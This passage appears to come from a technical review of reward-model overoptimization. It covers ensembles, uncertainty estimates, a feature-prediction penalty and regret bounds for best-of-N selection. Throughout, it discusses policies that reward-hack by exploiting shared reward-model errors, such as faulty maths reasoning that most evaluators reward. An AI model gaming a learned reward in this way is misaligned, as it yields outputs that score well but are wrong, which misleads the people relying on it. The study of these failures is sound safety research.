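Coste and colleagues concluded that cautious ensembles practically eliminate overoptimization. The difference between their result and Eisenstein and colleagues' probably comes mostly from the data. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the same large model labeled the training data and judged the results, so the only errors that counted were failures to learn that model's preferences. Those failures can differ between seeds. Reward models trained on human comparisons also learn patterns that an independent judge would call mistakes. The choice of judge mattered in Eisenstein and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, where PaLM 2 detected more reward hacking than the T5 judge trained on the same preferences.

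Coste and colleagues used a fine-tuning ensemble, the less diverse kind, so the type of ensemble can't explain their more favourable result. The range of N doesn't directly explain it either, because choosing among up to 12,500 responses should have made overoptimization more likely than choosing among 64. But Eisenstein and colleagues' evidence of reward hacking came from reinforcement learning, which moved the policy much further than best-of-64 could. Neither experiment shows how an ensemble trained on human preferences would choose among 12,500 responses.

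### Making the members differ

Much of the later work has tried to reduce the compute that ensembles need, often by having the members share more of the model. At the extreme, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten scoring layers, with only 20,480 trainable parameters in total, on top of one frozen language model with about 2 billion parameters. Running such an ensemble takes little more compute than running one reward model, but every layer works from the same internal description of the response. If that description omits something important, none of the ten layers can recover it.

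*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that a model with three scoring layers did about as well in reinforcement learning as an ensemble of three full reward models. The single model uses less compute, but full models built on the same pretrained model may not have been very diverse either.

LoRA is a middle option that leaves the shared model unchanged and trains a small set of extra matrices for each member. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) describes both LoRA ensembles and ensembles with separate scoring layers. According to a review of earlier work in *UMM-RM* (2025), LoRA ensembles protect better against reward hacking.

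LoRA members can still end up too similar. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) added a training term that rewards differences between the members' matrices. They stacked the matrices and maximized the nuclear norm of the result, which, for a fixed overall size, is larger when the rows point in more varied directions. Training adjusted only 1.25% of the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model, although calculating the norm took extra time.

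The diversity term raised that model's accuracy from 71.0% to 72.0% but did not change the accuracy of a much smaller one. It also made the ensemble's uncertainty rise more steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point, so heavily overoptimized responses were easier to tell apart from good ones. Training on the ensemble's mean score still led to overoptimization, which disappeared when Zhai and colleagues penalized the standard deviation. One model again supplied both the labels and the final scores for the summaries in that test, so the result provides little evidence about biases in human data.

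Models with different parameters can still make the same errors, and pushing them to differ more can make them worse. In tests on medical images, *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) found that uncertainty estimates improved as ensemble members became more diverse, but only up to a point, beyond which both accuracy and calibration declined.

Another approach is to vary the data. *POETS* (2026) gave each training example a different random weight for each member, which made an ensemble of policies more diverse. But random reweighting leaves any bias in the data roughly unchanged. If people chose the longer answer in 61% of the original comparisons, it will be the chosen answer in about 61% of every reweighted set.

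In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) trained five reward models with different length biases, using subsets of the data in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the comparisons. They then trained a policy to do well even by the least favourable of the five. The true reward in the experiment leaned towards long summaries, and this method generally worked best when the original data were balanced or favoured short ones instead. When longer summaries won more than 60% of the original comparisons, a single reward model did better.

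On conversation data with no deliberate bias, the policy trained with Fisch and colleagues' ensemble won 65.8% of comparisons with the starting policy, and the one trained with a single reward model won 65.6%. An ensemble of checkpoints from one training run gave no benefit. Varying the bias seems the most direct remedy for a shared error, but a developer has to know which bias to vary. Because the experiment tested policy training, the benefit of varying the bias when choosing among sampled responses is unproven.

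### Mixing model families

Developers can now get separately pretrained models without paying for the pretraining, by combining reward models built on different companies' language models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models based on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma and found that the two groups differ. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based model rated versions of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preferences, favoured "Freedom". The researchers also trained their own reward models with identical data and settings and found that the difference was hard to remove.

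An ensemble built only on Gemma probably wouldn't show its models' shared leaning as uncertainty. An ensemble that mixed two model families would, but their disagreement might reflect different values rather than a mistake by either model. Penalizing that disagreement would then favor answers that both families happen to score highly.

Some evidence suggests that mixing base models improves accuracy. In *BaseReward* (2025), adding a reward model with a different base to an ensemble raised the ensemble's average on text benchmarks from 80.7 to 82.7. But the added model was trained only on text, while the ensemble was meant for both images and text, so the gain may have come from adding a text specialist.

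Recent tests of correlation are less encouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer or with the same architecture tend to make the same errors, and so do accurate models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten language models acting as judges. By the formula above, the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and adding more similar judges would never raise that number to five. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge, though its data could not separate the possible causes.

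The overlap may be even larger for actual reward models. Afrin and Shihab estimated that four models in a mixed ensemble were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. However, they had to measure errors against another learned model, and they show that random errors in that reference model look exactly like an error shared by the whole ensemble. The true number could therefore be higher than 1.5.

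Combining evaluators also failed to remove shared errors in a training experiment. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used several language models to evaluate a policy's answers to GSM8K maths problems. Progress was smoother than with one evaluator, but accuracy eventually collapsed in the same way while the combined reward kept rising. The policy had learned faulty patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators rewarded.

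Detecting a mistake that every model shares takes evidence from outside the ensemble, such as human judgements or answers that a program can check. A second reward model is a doubtful substitute. Afrin and Shihab compared two reference models from different families and found that their scores correlated at 0.42 on maths problems but at −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Even with checkable answers, guaranteeing a useful bound on an ensemble's error takes a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab's method gave a valid but uninformative bound with 80 pairs of responses, and they estimate that useful precision would take about 100,000 pairs.

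## Can a single reward model show which of its scores to distrust?

A reward model normally outputs one number for each response, with no indication of how wrong it might be. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, ten reward models trained on the same data with the same settings gave widely varying scores to a short answer about who created Superman. A developer who had trained only one of them would have had no way to know that the scores varied.

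Ensembles reveal this variation by training more models. Estimating the uncertainty from a single reward model takes less compute, and can be done either by calculating how precisely the training comparisons determine a score or by measuring how unusual the response is.

Accurate estimates of the error in each score would be useful. The same paper simulates a choice among three options whose scores contain random errors of known size. A policy that ignored the error sizes had a 39% chance of doing worse than picking at random, while one that used them had a 0.15% chance. The sizes of a real reward model's errors are unknown, so the benefit depends on how well developers can estimate them.

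### Building an interval for a reward

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, construct a confidence interval for each reward. They use the fact that many reward models end in a linear layer. The earlier layers turn a prompt and response into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds up the results. If the earlier layers stay fixed, the human comparisons only have to determine the weights, and standard statistical theory gives the precision of the resulting reward:

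standard error = √( fᵀ S f / n )

Here f is the response's list of features, n is the number of comparisons, and S is a matrix estimated from them. S is large in directions where the compared responses rarely differed, because the comparisons contain little information about the weights in those directions. A 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimated reward to 1.96 above it.

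Suppose a reward depends on two features, clarity and humour. The responses compared in training often differed in clarity, so the weight on clarity has a standard error of 0.1. They rarely differed in humour, so its weight has a standard error of 0.5. Response A has a clarity of 1, a humour of 0.2, and an estimated reward of 2.0. Response B has 1 for both features and an estimated reward of 2.5. If the errors in the two weights are unrelated, the standard error of the reward is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or 0.14, for A and √(0.1² + 0.5²), or 0.51, for B. The lower end of the 95% interval is therefore 1.72 for A and 1.50 for B.

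Best-of-N picks B, while the pessimistic version ranks responses by the lower end of their intervals and picks A. This is the general pessimistic rule with the standard error as the uncertainty and c = 1.96 for a 95% interval. Real features have no such names, and Liu and colleagues took 2,048 of them per response from OPT-1.3B, an older open language model.

Their method also allows for annotators who differ in reliability. In the usual model, how often people prefer the better response depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Liu and colleagues multiply this gap by the annotator's reliability, which they estimate from background such as age, education and familiarity with language models. An annotator with zero reliability chooses at random, and one with negative reliability tends to prefer the worse response. Estimating reliability as well as reward adds uncertainty, which widens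 the intervals.

Ranking candidates by the lower end of each score's confidence interval has a proven upper bound on expected regret, measured against choosing the best candidate. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons would halve it. It also depends on how well the comparisons cover the features of the best candidates, but it doesn't require good coverage of bad ones.

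The proof assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features and that people's choices follow the assumed formula. In simulations where both assumptions held, the 95% intervals contained the true reward between 92% and 95% of the time. With real data, the intervals account only for the error from having a limited number of comparisons. If annotators consistently overrate long answers, more comparisons will narrow the interval around a reward that is too high.

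### Ranking by the lower end

Liu and colleagues trained their reward model on 80% of 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. They then generated 128 responses to each of 805 prompts with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and used Eurus-RM-7B, a separate reward model, to judge the selected responses.

They tested the lower end in four pairs of rules. One pair was ordinary best-of-N and its pessimistic version. The other three started from versions of best-of-N that already included a penalty, one for very short responses and two for moving away from the base policy. These are the judge's scores for ordinary best-of-N and for the version with a Wasserstein penalty, which in effect lowers a response's score according to its average distance from the base policy's other responses.

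| N | Best-of-N | Best-of-N, lower end | Wasserstein penalty | Wasserstein penalty, lower end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 | 387.2 | 386.0 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 | 358.8 | 364.2 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 | 359.9 | 371.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 | 352.9 | 355.4 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 | 342.5 | 345.9 |

The pessimistic version scored higher in 17 of 20 comparisons across all four pairs and five values of N. The comparisons reuse the same prompts and responses, and the paper gives no margins of error, so this is weaker evidence than it may seem. Still, ranking by the lower end probably helped a little.

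The pessimistic version of best-of-N did almost nothing to reduce overoptimization. Between N = 40 and N = 128, the judge's score fell by 50.5 points under best-of-N and by 50.1 under the pessimistic version. Both rules did worse with 128 responses than with 20. At N = 128, the pessimistic version scored about 5 points higher than best-of-N, while the Wasserstein penalty scored 98 points higher. Favouring responses that resembled the rest of the pool therefore helped far more than penalizing statistical uncertainty.

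One possible reason is that the intervals were all about equally wide. The paper compares two answers reviewing science fiction films and two giving recipes for a Bloody Mary. The estimated rewards differ by 0.02 in the first pair and by 1.55 in the second, but the 95% interval for the difference extends 1.16 either side of the estimate in both. If the widths vary this little in general, subtracting them will rarely change which response comes first. That would fit the small gains, but two examples can't establish that the widths are generally this similar.

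### Do the estimates match the errors?

*RewardUQ* compares four ways of estimating a reward's uncertainty. The first, a Bayesian linear layer, uses nearly the same formula as Liu and colleagues' interval. The second, dropout, runs one model 20 times with different features switched off at random and measures how much the rewards vary. The other two are ensembles whose members share a language model, one with 20 small scoring networks and the other with eight LoRA adapters.

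The researchers trained each method on three preference datasets and tested it on RewardBench, a benchmark of paired responses with known preferences. They counted a prediction as confident when the two responses' intervals did not overlap. A method scored well if many of its correct predictions and few of its wrong ones were confident.

The Bayesian linear layer scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks did better when both were trained on UltraFeedback, one of the three datasets. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that left the language model unchanged did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. With a general-purpose starting model, the LoRA ensemble and dropout did better because they could adjust the model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to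 overconfidence.

They also tested calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, people prefer a response in about 80% of the pairs where the model gives it an 80% chance of being preferred. The average gap between predicted and observed rates was typically below 10 percentage points. The upper and lower bounds on those probabilities did better, with an average violation typically below 4 points. But bounds can pass this test just by being wide. Bounds of 0% and 100% would never be violated, but they wouldn't help choose a response.

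*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang et al., 2026) reports a second comparison, which measures more directly whether uncertainty tracks error. It covers 13 methods and three datasets of responses with numerical ratings. Each method predicted the ratings of test responses and ranked its predictions by uncertainty. The researchers then measured accuracy on the least uncertain half. If the uncertainty estimates were uninformative, predictions in this half would be no more accurate than those in a random half.

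The table shows the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explained, where 1 would be perfect.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty estimate (random half) | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Dropout | 0.369 | 0.607 | 0.863 |
| Ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
| Best earlier method on each dataset | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
| Pan and colleagues' method | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

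Dropout and ensembles are common choices for reward models, but by this measure they did only slightly better than selecting a random half. They look better by average squared error, which dropout reduced from 0.611 to 0.437 on HelpSteer. Much of that reduction came from selecting responses whose ratings varied less.

Pan and colleagues' method, which ranks first in their own comparison, trains a reward model to predict several points in the distribution of a response's possible ratings, such as the median and the 10th and 90th percentiles. It then uses held-out ratings to adjust the predicted intervals until about 90% of them contain the actual rating. Each method in the table made its own predictions, so part of this method's lead may come from predicting ratings better. On the half of HelpSteer with the lowest estimated uncertainty, its predictions still left 46% of the variation in ratings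 unexplained.

Its intervals also reflect both ignorance and disagreement between people, so penalizing their width would steer selection away from divisive answers as well as poorly understood ones. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* estimates disagreement even more simply, by having a language model give a range of scores for a text and widen it if people would probably differ. But the experiment defines the true reward as the middle of that range, so it can't show whether the ranges match real errors.

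Neither comparison used its estimates to choose among many responses, which is a harder test. As with an ensemble's disagreement, selection will tend to favour responses whose errors the estimate misses. Even if 95% intervals are calibrated and errors are equally likely in either direction, the lower end will be too high for about 25 responses in a pool of 1,000. Pan and colleagues also warn that their intervals may be unreliable when responses differ greatly from those used for calibration.

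### Penalizing what a small network cannot predict

Yu and colleagues estimate uncertainty without human comparisons or ratings. Their method, called caution, reverses a technique for encouraging exploration in reinforcement learning. In the original technique, a program trains a small network to predict the output of a fixed one. The small network becomes accurate in situations the program has often visited and stays inaccurate in new ones. Its error can therefore serve as a bonus for exploring, but caution subtracts the error as a penalty.

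The method has four steps:

1. Take the numbers that one of the reward model's internal layers produces for a prompt and response. These are the target features, T. The main tests used the tenth layer.
2. Sample ordinary responses from the base policy. For the experiments, Yu and colleagues used up to 5,000 examples based on GSM8K training problems. Nobody has to label them.
3. Train a second network, the predictor, to produce the same features from the same text by minimizing the squared difference. Its output is P.
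4. When choosing among new responses, measure the predictor's error on each one and subtract it from the reward.

The rule returns the response with the highest value of

pessimistic score = reward − c × ‖P − T‖²

The double bars mean distance, so the penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and actual features. With only two features, an ordinary response might have the values 2.0 and 1.0 when the predictor gives 1.8 and 1.1, for a penalty of 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. An odd response might have the values 3.0 and −1.0 when the predictor gives 1.9 and 0.4, for a penalty of 1.21 + 1.96 = 3.17.

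Calculating the penalty takes about as much computation as calculating the reward. The reward model already produces the target features while scoring a response, so the only extra work is running the predictor, which can run in parallel with the reward model. A developer has to train the predictor only once, and Yu and colleagues did so on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

### What the theorem covers

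Yu and colleagues prove that caution outperforms best-of-N in a simplified setting. Each response is a list of numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The true reward is a weighted sum of these numbers that depends only on certain "familiar" directions. The learned reward is correct in those directions but adds a spurious term that depends on the unfamiliar ones.

In this setting, best-of-N always obtains the same share of the highest true reward in the pool:

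share obtained = 1 / √(1 + s²)

Here s is the spread of the spurious term divided by the spread of the true reward. If the spreads are equal, the share is 71%. With 1,000 responses and a true reward that has a standard deviation of 1, the best response has a true reward of about 3.2 on average, while the response best-of-N selects averages about 2.3. The loss grows in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of N.

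The expected loss under caution has an upper bound that doesn't depend on N. The highest available reward keeps rising as N grows, so the share of it obtained under caution approaches 100%. This requires c to be at least roughly as large as the spurious term's effect on the score, and a developer would not normally know the size of that effect.

The proof also explains why prediction error can detect unfamiliar responses. It assumes that the predictor's training examples vary only in the familiar directions. Training corrects the predictor in those directions but leaves its random starting weights unchanged in the others, where they still differ from the target's. The error on a new response therefore grows the further the response extends in the unfamiliar directions.

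Yu and colleagues describe the setting as a simplified abstraction, and it differs from their experiments in important ways. In the theorem, best-of-N's true reward keeps rising as N grows, though more slowly than it could. This agrees with Gui and colleagues' result for bell-curve errors unrelated to quality. The theorem therefore shows that caution can improve on best-of-N, but not how caution would prevent overoptimization.

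The theorem also assumes that the predictor is trained only on familiar directions, while the candidates vary in unfamiliar ones too. In the experiments, both the training responses and the candidates came from the base policy. In the theorem's setting, a linear predictor trained on responses distributed like the candidates would have matched the target in every direction, and the penalty would have disappeared. In practice, the method therefore has to rely on the predictor being imperfect.

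The most important assumption is that unfamiliar directions have no effect on true reward. If so, the features that make a response unusual can't make it better, and the penalty can't make the developer miss a good answer for being original.

### Accuracy on maths and reasoning

The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the base policy and a small reward model trained on data from OpenAssistant, a crowdsourced chatbot project. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on GSM8K, then tested it on new GSM8K problems, on the harder maths problems of MATH-500 and on BigBench-Hard, where most tasks are not mathematical. Peak accuracy in the table is the highest accuracy reached with any number of samples up to 512.

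| Selection by | GSM8K, peak | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, peak | MATH-500, N = 512 | BigBench-Hard, peak | BigBench-Hard, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Reward and penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty raised accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 by 9.6 percentage points. The combined rule also beat the reward model's best result at any N, so adding the penalty helped more than choosing the best N for the reward model alone would have.

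In the table, the combined rule's accuracy on GSM8K falls 1.5 points from its peak, although the paper describes accuracy as rising steadily with N. This small decline may not be typical, since another of the paper's GSM8K runs had none. On BigBench-Hard, the combined rule's accuracy fell by 7.5 points, so the penalty reduced overoptimization there but did not prevent it.

Selecting responses by the penalty alone, without the reward model's score, gave the best accuracy on MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard. On GSM8K at N = 512, adding the score back raised accuracy by less than a point. Yu and colleagues attribute these results to the reward model being unreliable on harder problems.

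### How strong the penalty has to be

Further GSM8K tests varied the penalty's weight from 0 (the reward model alone) to 1 (the penalty alone). The paper's formula subtracts a multiple, c, of the error from the reward, but these endpoints imply that the weights are shares. A share of 0.8 for the penalty leaves 0.2 for the reward, which is equivalent to c = 4. Because both quantities are standardized, a difference in the penalty then counts four times as much as an equal difference in the reward.

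The same tests compared two kinds of target. One was the reward model's internal features, and the other was the output of a network with random weights, as in the original exploration technique. These are the accuracies at N = 512:

| Penalty's share | Equivalent c | Reward model features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 72.5% | 71.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 76.0% | 72.1% |
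| 0.6 | 1.5 | 80.2% | 73.1% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 81.0% | 74.9% |
| 1 | Penalty alone | 79.8% | 72.9% |

A light penalty made little difference. Most of the improvement came once the penalty counted for more than the reward, so the method worked best when the penalty mostly overrode the reward model's scores. The researchers say the best weight will depend on the task and should be higher when the reward model is less reliable. A better reward model might need a much lighter penalty, but these experiments don't test that.

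With random features, accuracy was at most 74.9% at N = 512, and no penalty weight beat the reward model's own peak of 78.9%. The penalty therefore needs features that capture something meaningful about the text. This limits what the theorem can explain, since it covers random targets and not the reward model features that worked.

In a smaller test with 100 problems and 100 responses to each, using features from a deeper layer also improved final accuracy, from 77% with the second layer to 84% with the tenth.

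One might expect a more accurate predictor to give a better penalty, but the opposite happened when Yu and colleagues compared predictor designs:

| Predictor | Prediction error in training | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Four simplified designs | 0.242 to 0.281 | 81.3% to 82.2% |
| Two designs copying the reward model's structure | 0.127 | 78.4% and 80.2% |

The predictors that copied the reward model's structure had about half the error of the simplified ones but selected worse responses. The researchers attribute this to powerful predictors also learning to reproduce the features of unusual responses, which removes the signal the penalty depends on. A poor fit doesn't help in itself, though, since among the four simplified designs, the one with the lowest error had the highest accuracy.

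This makes the method harder to tune, because a developer can't tell from the training error whether the penalty will work and has to check it on problems with known answers. The differences between designs are also only slightly larger than the variation between experiments. What appears to be the same setup scored from 81.0% to 82.2% at N = 512 in different parts of the paper.

### Uncertainty or familiarity?

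Caution treats prediction error as a sign that the reward may be wrong, but its predictor learns only what the base policy's responses usually look like inside the reward model, not their rewards. A feature that has no effect on the final score can therefore add as much to the penalty as one that determines it. By contrast, the width of Liu and colleagues' interval depends on how much information the human comparisons provide about each weight.

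The reward model often scores familiar responses accurately, but not always. If the base policy often flatters the user and the reward model overrates flattery, the predictor's training data will include many flattering responses, so the penalty for them will be small. Yu and colleagues suggest ideally training the predictor on the prompts used to train the reward model. The penalty would then better reflect what the reward model has learned, but it still wouldn't detect errors in the human comparisons.

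The success of the penalty alone is evidence that it measures something other than uncertainty. Suppose one response has a reward of 0.1 and that score is almost certainly accurate, while another has a reward of 0.9 that could be off by 0.3. A rule that minimized uncertainty and ignored reward would choose the first response, which is worse. If the penalty measured only how reliable each score was, we would have no reason to expect it to pick correct answers when used alone. It picked them more often than the reward model did, so familiar responses were probably more likely to be marked correct on these tasks.

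The paper's examples suggest why. The prompt asked the base policy to end its response with four hash signs followed by the final number. The wrong response to the laundry problem described earlier, which the reward model ranked first out of 1,000, doesn't do this, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. The short, correct response to another problem, which had ranked 976th, follows the format and moved up to first.

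An appendix gives two more problems. In one, a borrower owes $100 at 2% interest a month and repays it after three months. The response with the high reward treats the rate as annual and gets $105, while the one the penalty favours gets the expected $106. In the other, a boy counts birds for a week, and the response with the high reward counts both two-day totals twice and gets an average of 64.29 instead of 40. In all three pairs of examples, the wrong response lacks the required ending and the correct one has it, so the examples can't show whether the penalty detects bad reasoning or bad formatting.

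Yu and colleagues partly acknowledge this, explaining that on easier problems most responses contain the right answer but some ignore the required format, and that the penalty filters those out. Filtering them out would raise measured accuracy only if correct answers in the wrong format were marked incorrect. If so, some of the reward model's decline may have come from choosing long, chatty responses that never stated the answer in the required format. The 1.7% on BigBench-Hard fits this explanation, because many of its questions have only a few possible answers and guessing would score much higher.

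Following the requested format is part of quality, particularly when another program has to read the answer, but a developer can check for the hash signs directly. The natural control would discard every response without them and then apply ordinary best-of-N. The published comparisons are with other selection rules, so they don't show how much caution would add to such a check. Comparing the penalty with the size of the reward model's error, among responses that all have the correct format, would test more directly whether caution measures uncertainty.

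### When an unusual answer deserves to win

Under caution, a response with a higher reward still loses if its lead is smaller than c times its extra penalty. At c = 4, a response whose penalty is one standard deviation above average needs a reward more than four standard deviations above average to beat a response with average reward and penalty. If the rewards follow a bell curve, the highest of 1,000 is about 3.2 standard deviations above average. An excellent answer that is even moderately unusual would therefore almost never win, even if the reward model gave it a high reward.

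With c = 0.25 it would need a lead of only a quarter of a standard deviation, but that weight left accuracy on GSM8K at 72.5%. In these tests, penalties strong enough to prevent most of the decline would also exclude nearly anything unusual. Yu and colleagues object that rules based on the chi-squared divergence are too conservative, and that objection therefore also applies to caution at the weights that worked best.

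How much this matters depends on why the developer is sampling so many responses. On GSM8K, the base policy usually gets the answer right, so a typical response is a good choice. On a hard problem, a correct response might appear only once in 200 attempts. A set of 512 samples would then have a 92% chance of including at least one correct response, but a selection rule that strongly favours familiar responses could still choose a common mistake instead.

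But rare answers don't always look unusual. If the correct response differs from the common mistake by only one line of arithmetic, its internal features may be just as easy to predict, and the penalty will make little difference. The risk is greater for tasks such as writing a proof or designing a program, where a better solution may take a form the base policy rarely produces.

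## How well can any selection rule do with an imperfect reward model?

No selection rule can choose well every time, because an imperfect reward model doesn't provide enough information. Huang and colleagues work out how large the unavoidable loss can be, and how much larger the loss can be with best-of-N.

### What a selection rule has to work with

Huang and colleagues analyze one prompt at a time. A selection rule can sample N responses from the base policy and obtain each one's score and its probability under the base policy, but it has no other access to either model. They call this the sample-and-evaluate framework and measure computation by N. True rewards and scores both range from 0 to a known maximum, which is 1 in all the examples here.

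Regret is the average true reward of a good comparison policy minus that of the selection rule, and the aim is to keep it small. The comparison policy can be any way of answering the prompt, including always giving the best possible response.

The reward model's accuracy enters through a single number, its mean squared error on the base policy's responses:

ε² = average of (score − true reward)²

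An ε of 0.01 could mean that every score is off by 0.01, or that one response in 10,000 has a score that is off by 1 and all the other scores are exactly right. The rare large error is much more dangerous to a rule that selects high-scoring responses from among thousands.

### The coverage coefficient

How much harm a given ε can do depends on how far the good policy is from the base policy. Huang and colleagues measure this with the coverage coefficient:

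C = average, over the good policy's responses, of (probability under the good policy / probability under the base policy)

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, and the base policy gives the good one 10% of the time and the poor one 90%. A policy that always gives the good response makes it ten times as likely, so C = 10. A policy that gives each response half the time has C = 0.5 × (0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × (0.5/0.9), or about 2.8. The base policy itself has C = 1, the lowest possible value.

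A low C means that the base policy already produces the good policy's responses fairly often. As Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) note in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, C − 1 is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies, although Huang and colleagues define the divergence as half that value.

### How errors grow away from the base policy

A selection rule produces a different mix of responses than the base policy does. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how much larger the reward model's average error can be for that mix than for the base policy's.

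Let p(y) be the probability of response y under the base policy, q(y) its probability under some other policy, and e(y) the size of the error in its score. The other policy's average error is the sum of q(y) × e(y) over all responses. Multiplying and dividing by √p(y) splits each term into two factors:

q(y) × e(y) = [ q(y) / √p(y) ] × [ √p(y) × e(y) ]

By the inequality, a sum of products is at most the square root of the sum of the first factors squared, times the square root of the sum of the second factors squared. The squares of q(y) / √p(y) add up to the policy's coverage coefficient, C, and the squares of √p(y) × e(y) add up to ε². Therefore:

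average error under the policy ≤ √C × ε = √(Cε²)

In the example with two responses, let ε = 0.1. For the policy that always gives the good response, C is 10, so the reward model's average error is at most 0.32. The error reaches that limit if the reward model is wrong only about the good response, since 10% of 0.32² is about 0.01, which is ε².

This bounds the regret of any rule whose average score is at least as high as the good policy's. The good policy's true reward exceeds its average score by at most √(Cε²). If the rule's coefficient is C′, its average score exceeds its true reward by at most √(C′ε²). The regret is therefore at most √(Cε²) + √(C′ε²). A rule can do well by finding responses that score as highly as the good policy's, provided that its coefficient isn't much larger than C.

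### The loss no rule can avoid

Huang and colleagues also prove a limit in the other direction. Take any prompt, any base policy and any selection rule, and choose a value of C from 16 up to the largest coefficient any policy could have. There is then a true reward, a reward model with mean squared error no greater than ε² and a comparison policy with a coefficient no greater than C for which

regret ≥ ¼ × √(Cε²)

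The proof uses a reward model that gives every response a score of zero. An adversary sees how often the rule picks each response, then chooses a true reward under which those picks do badly, while keeping the errors within ε². If the rule stays close to the base policy, the adversary rewards rare responses that the rule seldom picks, and a policy that favours them does better. If the rule moves far from the base policy, the adversary lowers the reward of the responses it favours, and the base policy does better.

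This construction allows true rewards below zero, which the framework otherwise excludes. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit of the same order for rewards between 0 and 1 and a prompt with one best answer, whenever C is at least 2. It also considers the case where a developer may submit several answers and only the best one counts. Submitting four would halve the part of the limit that depends on √(Cε²), but it wouldn't reduce the part that comes from misjudging the best answer.

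With C = 16 and ε = 0.01, √(Cε²) is 0.04, so the worst-case regret of any rule is at least 0.01. A rule based on the chi-squared divergence achieves regret of order 0.04, so this lower bound is tight up to a constant factor.

The square root of C appears because the reward model scores responses one at a time. Hosseini and colleagues study selection with a model that predicts which of two responses people prefer, without assuming that each response has its own reward. The unavoidable loss is then proportional to ε × C, where C is the largest coefficient any policy could have. Poor coverage has a larger effect here because each prediction involves two responses, and both may be much more likely than they were under the base policy.

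### The two jobs of N

Without constants and logarithms, and with a maximum reward of 1, Huang and colleagues' guarantee for best-of-N is

regret of at most about C/N + √(Nε²)

This holds once N is somewhat larger than C.

The C/N term is the loss from failing to sample good enough responses. A rule with access to the good policy could try to imitate it by choosing among the N samples. It could reproduce the responses that the good policy makes up to about N times as likely as the base policy does, because they will probably appear in the samples, but it would often miss responses with a higher ratio. The average ratio over the good policy's responses is C, so at most a fraction C/N of them can have a ratio above N, and the imitator loses at most about C/N. Best-of-N chooses from the same samples and always gets a score at least as high as the imitator's, so any further loss must come from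 errors in the scores.

The √(Nε²) term accounts for those errors. Best-of-N can make a response at most N times as likely as it was under the base policy, so its coverage coefficient is at most N. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits its average error to √(Nε²). The scores of the good policy's responses also have an error of about √(Cε²), but this is smaller because N is larger than C.

These are the two terms for C = 16 and ε = 0.01:

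| N | C/N | √(Nε²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 137 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.0016 | 1.00 |

At N = 10,000, the search is nearly perfect, but the error term equals the maximum reward, so the guarantee no longer rules out losing all of the reward.

N is the only setting in best-of-N, so it determines both how widely the method searches and how far it can move from the base policy. Searching more widely therefore reduces protection against errors. The best compromise is roughly where the two terms are equal, at N = (C/ε)^(2/3). Each term is then (Cε²)^(1/3), which is proportional to ε^(2/3), while the attainable regret is proportional to ε.

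In the example, tuned best-of-N has a regret of about 0.12, three times the attainable 0.04. The ratio grows as the reward model improves. With ε = 0.001, the attainable regret would fall to 0.004, but best-of-N's would fall only to about 0.025, six times as much.

### Can best-of-N really do this badly?

An upper bound on regret might simply reflect a loose proof, but Huang and colleagues construct problems in which best-of-N does lose about this much. One of them has three possible responses. With C = 16, ε = 0.01 and N = 10,000, it looks like this:

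| Response | Probability under the base policy | True reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 in 16 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Bad | 1 in 20,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Ordinary | All the rest | 0 | 0 |

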